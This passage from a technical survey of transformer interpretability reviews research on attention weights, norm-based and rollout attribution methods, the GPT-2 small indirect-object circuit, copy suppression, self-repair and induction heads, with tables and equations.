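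The length of a transformed vector also depends on how common the word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency, with 1 for the most common, and found that rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Commas, full stops and BERT's special tokens are very common, so they could have produced this result by themselves. Without them, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so rare words still have longer vectors. A head therefore takes less from "the" than from a rare noun with the same weight. This seems sensible for a model trained to guess missing words, since "the" is compatible with so many of them.

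### A test on word alignment

Word links in translation can be checked against human judgment, because people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English and used the attention from its decoder to the German sentence. They linked each English word to a German word in two ways, by the highest attention weight and by the longest weighted vector, and compared both sets of links with human ones. The alignment error rate measures the mismatch, with 0 for a perfect match.

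Each row of the decoder's attention weights could be paired with either the English word the decoder has just received or the one it is about to produce. When the decoder has just received "a" and is about to produce "student", its early layers attend to "ein" (a) and its later layers to "Schüler" (student). Kobayashi and colleagues therefore scored the links under both pairings and averaged the error rates over five training runs.

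| English word linked | Layers | Weights only | Norm-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word about to be produced | Mean of all | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| | Best | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word just received | Mean of all | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| | Best | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Including the vectors' lengths lowered the error rate by 5 to 8 points in every comparison. Much of the gain has the same cause as in BERT. The end-of-sentence marker often had a high weight but a short vector. The best layer's error rate was 25.0, between those of two word-alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0).

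However, the choice of English word mattered more than the lengths did, lowering the error rate of the plain weights by 18 points in the best layers. Earlier researchers had found that attention in transformers gives noisy alignments, and part of the noise may have come from linking the weights to the wrong word.

Picking the best layer normally requires the links marked by humans. Kobayashi and colleagues found that they could instead pick the layer with the largest average contributions, which also had an error rate of 25.0. The same rule gave an error rate of 83.0 when they scored links for the word about to be produced, and they did not explain the difference. The likely reason is that both figures come from the same layer. If that layer aligns the word just received, nearly all of its links will be wrong for the next word.

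Agreement with human links is evidence of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it does not prove that the model relied on those German words.

### Different weights, same output

Some changes to a head's attention weights have no effect on its output. Suppose the transformed vectors of three tokens are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

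Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that the same thing happens in BERT with long texts. A value in BERT has 64 entries, so a head's transformed vectors span at most 64 dimensions however many tokens there are. A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ weights in each row. Keeping the output fixed puts at most 64 constraints on these weights, and requiring them to add up to 1 adds another. For texts of more than 65 tokens, this leaves at least $n - 65$ independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the output, or at least 63 for a text of 128 tokens.

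Small steps in these directions keep every weight positive, so the alternatives are valid attention weights. The steps have to be smaller when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, because the other weights are already close to zero.

These alternative weights leave the prediction exactly the same, whereas Jain and Wallace's left it almost unchanged. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights applies here too, since the head's queries and keys might never produce the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a definition that counts an alternative only if the head could compute it. The proof shows that a head's output does not determine its weights, but the model still computed one particular set, which anyone can inspect.

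Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no effect. In their notation, $A$ is the attention pattern and $T$ has the transformed vectors as its rows. They split $A$ into a part $A^{\parallel}$, for which $A^{\parallel}T = 0$, and a part $A^{\perp}$ at right angles to it, which they call effective attention:

$$A\,T = (A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp})\,T = A^{\perp}\,T$$

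For texts shorter than 64 tokens, effective attention was the same as ordinary attention, and the two diverged as texts got longer. The peaks at the separator in BERT's middle layers and at punctuation in its last layers disappeared. This fits the result from norm-weighted attention, probably because in both cases a token's weight can change a lot with little effect on the sum if its transformed vector is close to zero.

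However, effective attention is a poor guide to individual tokens. In the example with vectors 0, 1 and 2, both sets of weights turn into 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so the middle token gets an effective weight of 0.2 even if the head gave it no weight. Effective attention depends only on the transformed vectors and the output, so any two patterns with the same output have the same effective attention.

Effective weights can also be negative and need not add up to 1. Naim and Asher's variant, described earlier, keeps the sum at 1 but can still produce negative weights. Norm-weighted contributions need not add up to 1 either, but they are never negative, and the method works for texts of any length.

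### Transformers that match brackets

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Their models learned strings of balanced brackets, in which "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" is not. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to know the type of the last unclosed bracket. One would expect a head to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that did.

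Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket nested at most four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not have the expected form. The patterns also varied with the random seed. To measure this variation, Wen and colleagues added up the squared differences between the second-layer patterns of two models on the same string. The average over 40 seeds was 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for entirely random patterns.

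Their theory explains how such different patterns can work. A matched pair of brackets has no bearing on what comes next, so its two contributions to the second layer's sum should cancel:

$$u(\text{open}) + u(\text{close}) = 0$$

Here $u$ is a bracket's transformed vector multiplied by its unnormalised attention weight. If the pair left a remainder, inserting the pair many times would make the remainder swamp everything else in the sum, including the information about the unmatched bracket. Wen and colleagues prove that this balance is necessary for perfect predictions on strings of any length, and that it is sufficient in a suitably built model. (For the proofs they assume a first layer that passes on only each bracket's type and depth.)

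The balance condition allows many attention patterns, even uniform attention if the vectors of matching brackets are opposite. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with uniform attention can generate balanced strings of any length, and the uniform-attention models they trained were more than 99% accurate. A heat map of such a model's attention does not show which brackets match, because the model solves the task using the vectors and the layers that process their sum.

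The trained models had not learned the task perfectly and did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Models that violated the balance condition more did worse on these strings, and adding a penalty that encouraged balance improved the results. Design also affected how much the attention patterns varied between seeds. With one version of the simplified first layer, the average difference fell from over 2 to 0.24.

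Each pattern may still be accurate for its own model, as with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary. But a researcher cannot assume that a successful model will have a readable pattern, or that a failure to find one means the model lacks the ability. Bracket strings are far simpler than language, though. Readable patterns can emerge, as in BERT's direct-object head, and Wen and colleagues accept that they can.

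### The rest of the attention block

Norm-weighted attention compares the tokens within a head, but it does not compare the heads' output with the vector already in the residual stream. BERT adds the two and then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each entry by a learned factor. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the measure to include both the addition and the normalisation.

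Layer normalisation appears to prevent a split into one term per token, since the standard deviation depends on the entire sum. But once the model has processed a text, this standard deviation is a known number, and the remaining operations are linear. If $y = \sum_j y_j$ is the vector before normalisation, then

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $m$ is the mean of the entries, $s$ their standard deviation, $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The split is exact.

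Kobayashi and colleagues grouped the terms into those from other positions and those from the position itself, and calculated what they call the mixing ratio:

$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{from other positions}\|}{\|\text{from other positions}\| + \|\text{from position } i\|}$$

The table gives the average for BERT under increasingly complete measures.

| What the measure includes | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|
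| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Norm-weighted attention | 85.2% |
| Norm-weighted attention and the residual stream | 22.3% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% |

Almost everything in a new vector seems to come from other words when only the attention weights are considered, but less than a fifth does when the whole attention block is included. RoBERTa's share was 16.2%. BERT's masked tokens took in more context than average in the middle and later layers (19–30%, against 15–20%), as one would expect, since the model has to fill them in.

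Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that low mixing may explain why Michel and colleagues, among others, could remove or flatten many heads with little effect. They may be partly right, but a small vector can still carry information the model needs, as RoBERTa needed its heads' output to find names in Hassid and colleagues' experiment. Small amounts of mixing can also add up over 12 layers.

The length of a position's own vector may also exaggerate how much of the original word survives. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) note in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* that the vectors of different tokens in these models tend to point in similar directions. Some of the length that the residual stream preserves is therefore common to all tokens rather than specific to the original word.

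### From one layer to the whole model

In later layers, a position's vector already contains information from other positions. Relating a late attention pattern to the input words therefore requires tracing that information back through the layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow.

Attention rollout averages the weights of all heads in each layer and assumes that the heads and the residual stream contribute equally. It then multiplies the layers' patterns together:

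$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents each position's link to itself. Suppose a text has two tokens, and in both layers of a two-layer model the first token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to the second, while the second gives 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to itself. After averaging with the identity, the first token's row is 0.6 and 0.4, and the second's is 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying the two layers' matrices then attributes $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.48$ of the first token's final vector to the first input token and 0.52 to the second.

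Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each input word to the final vector. The narrowest pipe limits the flow along a single path, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along that path.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They compared the measures with input gradients and with how much the probability of the right answer changed when they replaced a word with an unknown-word marker. The table shows average rank correlations for 2,000 sentences.

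| Measure | Replacing words: first layer | Replacing words: last layer | Gradients: first layer | Gradients: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with replacement much better than the plain weights do. But the plain weights of the first layer agree with it nearly as well (0.69), and they need no further calculation. On a small relative of BERT trained to classify sentiment, the last-layer correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for plain weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

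Rollout also assumes that the heads and the residual stream contribute equally. This gives a mixing ratio of 48.6% in BERT, more than double the 22.3% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for the same two components. Researchers still use the method. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the "influence" in its results as a property of the rollout calculation, not an exact account of how the model's vectors change.

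Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, replaced the attention weights in rollout with vector lengths. Their method, also called GlobEnc, includes the residual connections and both layer normalisations in each BERT layer, one after the attention heads and one after the MLP. It leaves out the direct contribution of the MLP. They used rank correlation to compare the scores after rollout with gradient saliency, in versions of BERT fine-tuned for sentiment (SST-2), inference (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

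| Measure used in rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, residual stream fixed at one half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| With the actual residual stream | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| With the first normalisation as well | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| With both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

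Abnar and Zuidema's original method, in the second row, is useless on these tasks by this standard. Nearly all of the improvement comes from adding the vector lengths and the actual residual stream.

The row with only the first normalisation shows that a more complete description of part of a layer can give a worse picture of the whole model. The measure in that row covers more of the attention block than the one above it, but the correlation falls sharply and recovers only when the second normalisation is also included. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that the two normalisations improve the analysis only when used together.

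The test itself uses gradients as the standard, so the earlier objections to judging attention by its agreement with gradients apply here too.

### Contributions that cancel

A more basic limitation of lengths is that they ignore direction. If two tokens contribute vectors of length 0.30 and 0.20 that point in opposite directions, both count as substantial under norm-weighted attention, but their sum has a length of only 0.10. The bracket models are an extreme case, since the contributions of a matched pair can be long and still cancel completely.

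Ferrando and colleagues gave this as one reason to replace the length. Another was that a few entries in these models' vectors are far larger than the rest, and squaring the entries to calculate a length makes them dominate. Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each token's vector $T_i(x_j)$ comes to the output $y_i$ of the attention block, using the sum of absolute differences:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\right)}$$

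ALTI then combines the layers by rollout. Ferrando and colleagues evaluated it with a test that did not depend on gradients. They deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only those words. ALTI beat the gradient methods in BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of BERT, on three sentiment datasets and a verb-agreement task. The margin was small for short sentences but clear for long reviews. As in other deletion tests, the shortened texts are unlike those in training, which may account for some of the effect.

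ALTI does not fully solve the problem of opposed contributions. In the example, the vector of 0.30 lies 0.20 from the output, which is more than the output's length of 0.10, so it scores zero. The opposing vector also scores zero. *Contribution Weights* (2026) keeps the signs by projecting each token's vector onto the head's output and expressing the result as a fraction of the output's length. The two tokens then get 3 and −2, which add up to 1 and show the cancellation.

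### From the output of a head to the answer

A long vector that points the same way as the head's output may still be irrelevant to the answer. For instance, a head could add a lot of information about verb tense in a model whose only task is to judge sentiment. Researchers still use lengths to summarise how active a head is. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages the length of each head's output, but measures it before the output matrix is applied, and that matrix can shrink some directions and stretch others. The paper tests causal contribution separately, by zero ablation. Some later work on retrieval heads scores a head by how much its output points towards the right answer.

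Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, followed each word's contribution all the way to the prediction. They criticise rollout for reducing every contribution to one number per layer, which discards the direction that later layers respond to. DecompX keeps a separate vector for each input word $k$ at every position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

$$x_i^{\ell} = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

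DecompX passes these vectors through the heads, normalisations and MLPs, and finally through the classifier, to give each word a positive or negative score for each class. If the method also divides the model's learned constants among the words, the scores for each class add up to its logit. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently did better than gradient methods and earlier vector methods on standard faithfulness tests.

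DecompX can only approximate each word's share of an MLP's output, because the activation function is not linear. For each unit, it divides the function's output by its input and multiplies each word's contribution to the input by that ratio. The resulting scores add up to the exact output, but the score for a single word can be wrong. Suppose a unit outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, and two words contribute 2 and −3. The input is −1, so the output and the ratio are both 0, and both words get a score of 0, even though the unit would have output 2 without the second word.

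Value Zeroing, the method in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer, runs the rest of that layer, and measures how much the direction of each output vector changes. The measurement therefore includes the MLP's effect without approximating it. Modarressi and colleagues object that the method's results for whole models still depend on rollout.

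DecompX and Value Zeroing both take the layer's attention weights as given. If a model reads that Sandra is in the garden and has to answer "Where is Sandra?", the name in the question may matter mainly because it makes a head attend to the sentence about Sandra. Both methods can credit "garden" for the information the head moved, but neither credits the name in the question for directing the head there.

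## Name movers and copy suppression: similar patterns, opposite effects, 2022–2023

Researchers have to intervene on the connection between two heads to find out how one changes where the other attends. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, completes one kind of sentence. Some of the heads they found attend to the right answer and make the model less likely to give it.

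### Completing a sentence about Mary and John

In indirect-object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences with random names, places and objects, the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

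A simple rule solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 heads, which they sort into seven classes. (Researchers who study GPT-2 number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.)

| Class | Heads | Typical attention | Proposed function |
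|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" to the first | Signal that "John" is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" to "went" | The same |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
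| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Final "to" to one or both names | Replace the name movers if these are removed |

(The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John".)

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets every later component respond. The measured effect therefore combines what the head adds to the answer itself with what it causes later heads to do. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. To measure the direct effect of head 9.9 on the answer, they would proceed as follows:

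1. Run the model on the original sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", and store those outputs too.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give head 9.9 its output from the altered sentence and hold every other head at its original output.

The altered sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name, so it doesn't identify the answer. No other head's output can change in the third run, so any change in the logit difference comes from head 9.9, either directly or through the MLPs, whose outputs can still change.

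The method can also test a connection between two heads. To find out whether head 8.6 affects where the name movers attend, the experimenter uses the third run only to record the name movers' queries, then inserts those queries in a fourth run and lets the rest of the model run normally. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits in this way, finding each class of head through its effect on a class they already knew. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the method into a general formalism for claims about which parts of a model produce a behaviour.

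### The same attention, the opposite effect

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the answer. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 sharply increased it. The normal output of those last two heads therefore makes "Mary" less likely.

Attention patterns would not reveal this. From the final word, the name movers give the right name an average weight of 0.59, and the negative name movers attend to it too. What differs is the OV circuit. The model calculates the logit of a name $N$ by multiplying the final residual-stream vector by a fixed vector $u_N$. If one ignores the layer normalisation before this step, a head's direct contribution to the logit is

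$$h \cdot u_N = \sum_j \alpha_j\, f(x_j) \cdot u_N$$

The attention weights $\alpha_j$ are never negative, so the sign of a head's contribution to a logit depends on the direction of the transformed vectors. In an invented example, two heads both give "Mary" a weight of 0.6, but $f(x_{\text{Mary}}) \cdot u_{\text{Mary}}$ is 5 in the first head and −4 in the second. The first then adds 3.0 to the logit of "Mary" and the second subtracts 2.4. Norm-weighted attention would not show this difference in sign either, because it uses only the length of $f(x)$.

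Wang and colleagues tested whether each head raises or lowers the logit of the name it attends to. They applied the head's OV circuit to the vectors of names, as if the head had put all its attention on one name, and counted how often that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of the output reversed, the negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

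Attention weights are quite informative once the OV circuit is known. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. A reader who knows that head 9.9 copies names can therefore learn something from its attention to "Mary", but a reader with only the heat map might wrongly conclude the same about head 10.7.

### How the circuit rules out "John"

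The name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John" because of the queries they compute at the final "to". Wang and colleagues used path patching to find four S-inhibition heads that influence these queries. When they patched all four, the name movers shifted attention to the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They are essential to the right answer, although on a heat map they would seem to favour the wrong name. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) swapped head outputs at the last word between prompts and looked for the smallest set of heads sufficient to control the answer. In GPT-2 small, this set was three of the four S-inhibition heads and no name movers.

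The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where it first occurred. To separate these two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. For instance, outputs from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" carry the right name but the wrong position, because the first "John" is now where "Mary" was. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

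| Information about the name | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative value means that the model now prefers "John". The results are close to a simple sum,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Adding words to the start of the other sentences made no difference, so the signal probably concerns the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

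Much of this position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Induction heads ordinarily attend from the second "John" to "went" and raise the logit of "went". Here the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to identify which "John" is the repeated one and where it first occurred.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on a name's position or the name itself by patching both kinds of heads together. Patching in outputs from text with altered name positions lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from text with different names in the same positions lowered it less than 8% as much. So the induction heads in this circuit contribute a pointer to an earlier place in the text, although the experiment does not separate their contribution from that of the duplicate-token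 heads. How the pointer works remained unclear.

### Labels based on patterns and on interventions

Path patching provides the evidence that each class of heads affects the answer, but the labels need further evidence, because a head can influence the S-inhibition heads without doing what its name suggests.

The labels "name mover" and "negative name mover" have the best support, because the evidence for them includes both the heads' direct effect on the logits and a test of their OV circuits. "S-inhibition" describes the change in the name movers' attention that Wang and colleagues produced by intervention.

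By contrast, the labels "duplicate-token" and "previous-token" come mainly from attention patterns, on these sentences and on random tokens. Wang and colleagues say they did not have time to check whether the duplicate-token heads' QK circuits detect repeated tokens and their OV circuits copy positions. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 passed tests of both attention and copying on repeated random tokens. That supports calling them induction heads in general, but copying is not their role in this circuit.

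"Backup name mover" is the loosest label. It covers eight heads that influenced the answer by more than 2% after the name movers were removed and did not belong to any other class. Four of them resemble name movers, two copy both names about equally, and one copies "John" more than "Mary".

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads differed from the full model by only 0.1, even though it left out two heads with large effects. A close match in logit difference is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

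They therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the results. The circuit and the model behaved similarly when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full logit difference. The model evidently has other ways of doing the task that the 26-head circuit leaves out.

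The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about the model's mistakes. If GPT-2 small rules out names that occur twice, repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

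### Head L10H7 as a copy suppressor

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers might hedge the model's predictions, since confident mistakes are costly in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7 or L10H7, on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its effect on names is one case of a more general function, copy suppression, which has three steps:

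1. Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes other tokens, such as "war", more likely.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the text, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Copying gives the right answer here, and the suppression is too weak to change it.

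McDougall and colleagues tested this account on ordinary text by sampling from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 improved most. In 80% of the sample, the model was predicting, before L10H7 acted, a token that had appeared in the context, and that token was both one of the two the head attended to most and one of the ten whose logits it lowered most.

For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", L10H7 lowers the logit of "Adobe", which makes the correct next word, "passwords", more likely.

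### Testing the OV and QK circuits

McDougall and colleagues then used the weights of the head's OV circuit to calculate how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change every token's logit. If L10H7 suppresses what it attends to, attending to a token should lower that token's own logit especially strongly. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". When L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention on real text, that token was among the ten in 78.2% of cases.

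For the QK circuit, they built an artificial query from a single token's output vector $u_N$, as if the model were predicting that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The predicted token's own key scored highest in 95.7% of cases.

This result could be misleading, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into logits. A head that just attends to earlier copies of the current token might therefore also pass the test. McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with queries that represented the current token instead of a predicted one, and the match was much weaker.

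Both tests use idealised inputs, which leave out some of what real inputs contain. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the keys on real text to the part that identifies the token, L10H7's attention to important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Reducing the queries to the predicted token also removed much of the attention in many cases. The head evidently also uses other information, which the researchers could not identify.

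### How much of the head's effect copy suppression explains

To measure how much of L10H7's behaviour they had explained, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly. They compared the damage with that from mean-ablating the head's direct effect:

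$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal predictions and the altered ones. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect on OpenWebText, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most.

The percentage depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the effect by the average change in the model's loss, but 45% if increases and decreases in loss are not allowed to cancel. The same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but the test is too lenient to treat 76.9% as the share of the head's behaviour that is specific to copy suppression.

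The procedure also keeps the head's own attention weights for the tokens that pass the filter. When McDougall and colleagues instead calculated the attention from the model's predictions for the tokens in the context, they recovered only 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting two adjustments for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. So they have a good account of what L10H7 does to a token it attends to, but a weaker account of how strongly it will attend to that token.

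Like most heads in the last layers, L10H7 reduces the model's loss on average but harms almost as many predictions as it helps. Removing L10H7's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which fits the idea of hedging. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether the head developed for that reason.

### Why the negative heads attend to "Mary"

If copy suppression explains the negative heads' behavior, they should attend to "Mary" only because the name movers have already predicted it. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name-mover output that the negative heads receive with name-mover output from a sentence with unrelated names. Both negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names. The weight on "Mary" exceeded the weight on the first "John" by an average of 0.08 in L10H7 and 0.0006 in L11H10.

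L10H7 therefore attends to "Mary" mainly because of the model's prediction, but someone who saw the heat map could easily mistake this attention for a cause of the prediction.

The component of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" was slightly less important than the rest of their output in making L10H7 attend more to "Mary" than to "John". This does not fit the simplest version of copy suppression, in which L10H7 responds to that component.

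### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The negative heads lowered the logit of "Mary" less than before, and head 10.7 began to favour it. The backup heads favoured "Mary" more strongly. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it can make ablation understate a head's importance.

Copy suppression explains the change in the negative heads, since without the name movers there is less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all the later heads and attributed 39% of the total to the two negative heads. The backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to the predicted name because of the name movers' output, so when that output disappears, they attend to the name more and copy it.

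Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that compensation between whole layers occurs even in language models trained without dropout. Dropout may contribute to compensation in GPT-2, but models can learn to compensate without it.

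Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

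Possibly 30% of this compensation comes from the final layer normalisation. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the others' shortens the residual-stream vector, so dividing by its size makes the remaining contributions larger, even if no other head changes its output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backup components switch on after a loss. They shifted the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 step by step from their normal values to the values they take when the two names are exchanged, and measured the contribution of ten later heads. Seven of the ten changed roughly in proportion to the intervention, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure should stay constant at first and then change abruptly. All seven worked against the name movers. Head 10.7 responded most strongly, about seven times as much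 as the next head.

On this account, the later heads already counteract the name movers in a normal run, and ablation only removes what they counteract. This fits copy suppression in L10H7 well. The evidence is weaker for the backup heads, whose responses were much smaller and in two cases indistinguishable from zero. The intermediate steps also show only that the responses are smooth, since a gentle curve would have fitted them too.

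Whole layers can also oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output during normal operation in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism cannot explain its negative name movers.

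## Induction heads and the credit for in-context learning, 2022–2026

In Wang and colleagues' circuit, induction heads helped mark the repeated name, but their usual function is to continue text that has occurred before. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that these heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using information in its prompt. Researchers who later experimented on larger models attributed much of this ability to another kind of head. The two sides used different measures of in-context learning and different methods for choosing which heads to remove, one based on attention patterns and the other on intervention.

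### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again. Two heads in different layers make "Curie" the likely next token:

1. At "Curie", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to "Marie" and adds information about it to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Marie", the induction head computes a query that matches keys containing "Marie" as the preceding token. The key at "Curie" does, so the head attends there.
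3. The induction head's OV circuit raises the logit of the token it attends to, "Curie".

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training. They need two layers because a head computes each position's key only from the vector at that position, and the vector at "Curie" contains no information about "Marie" until a head in an earlier layer copies it there.

Olsson and colleagues tested this requirement by changing the architecture. They replaced each key with a mixture of the position's own key and the previous position's, in proportions that the model learned:

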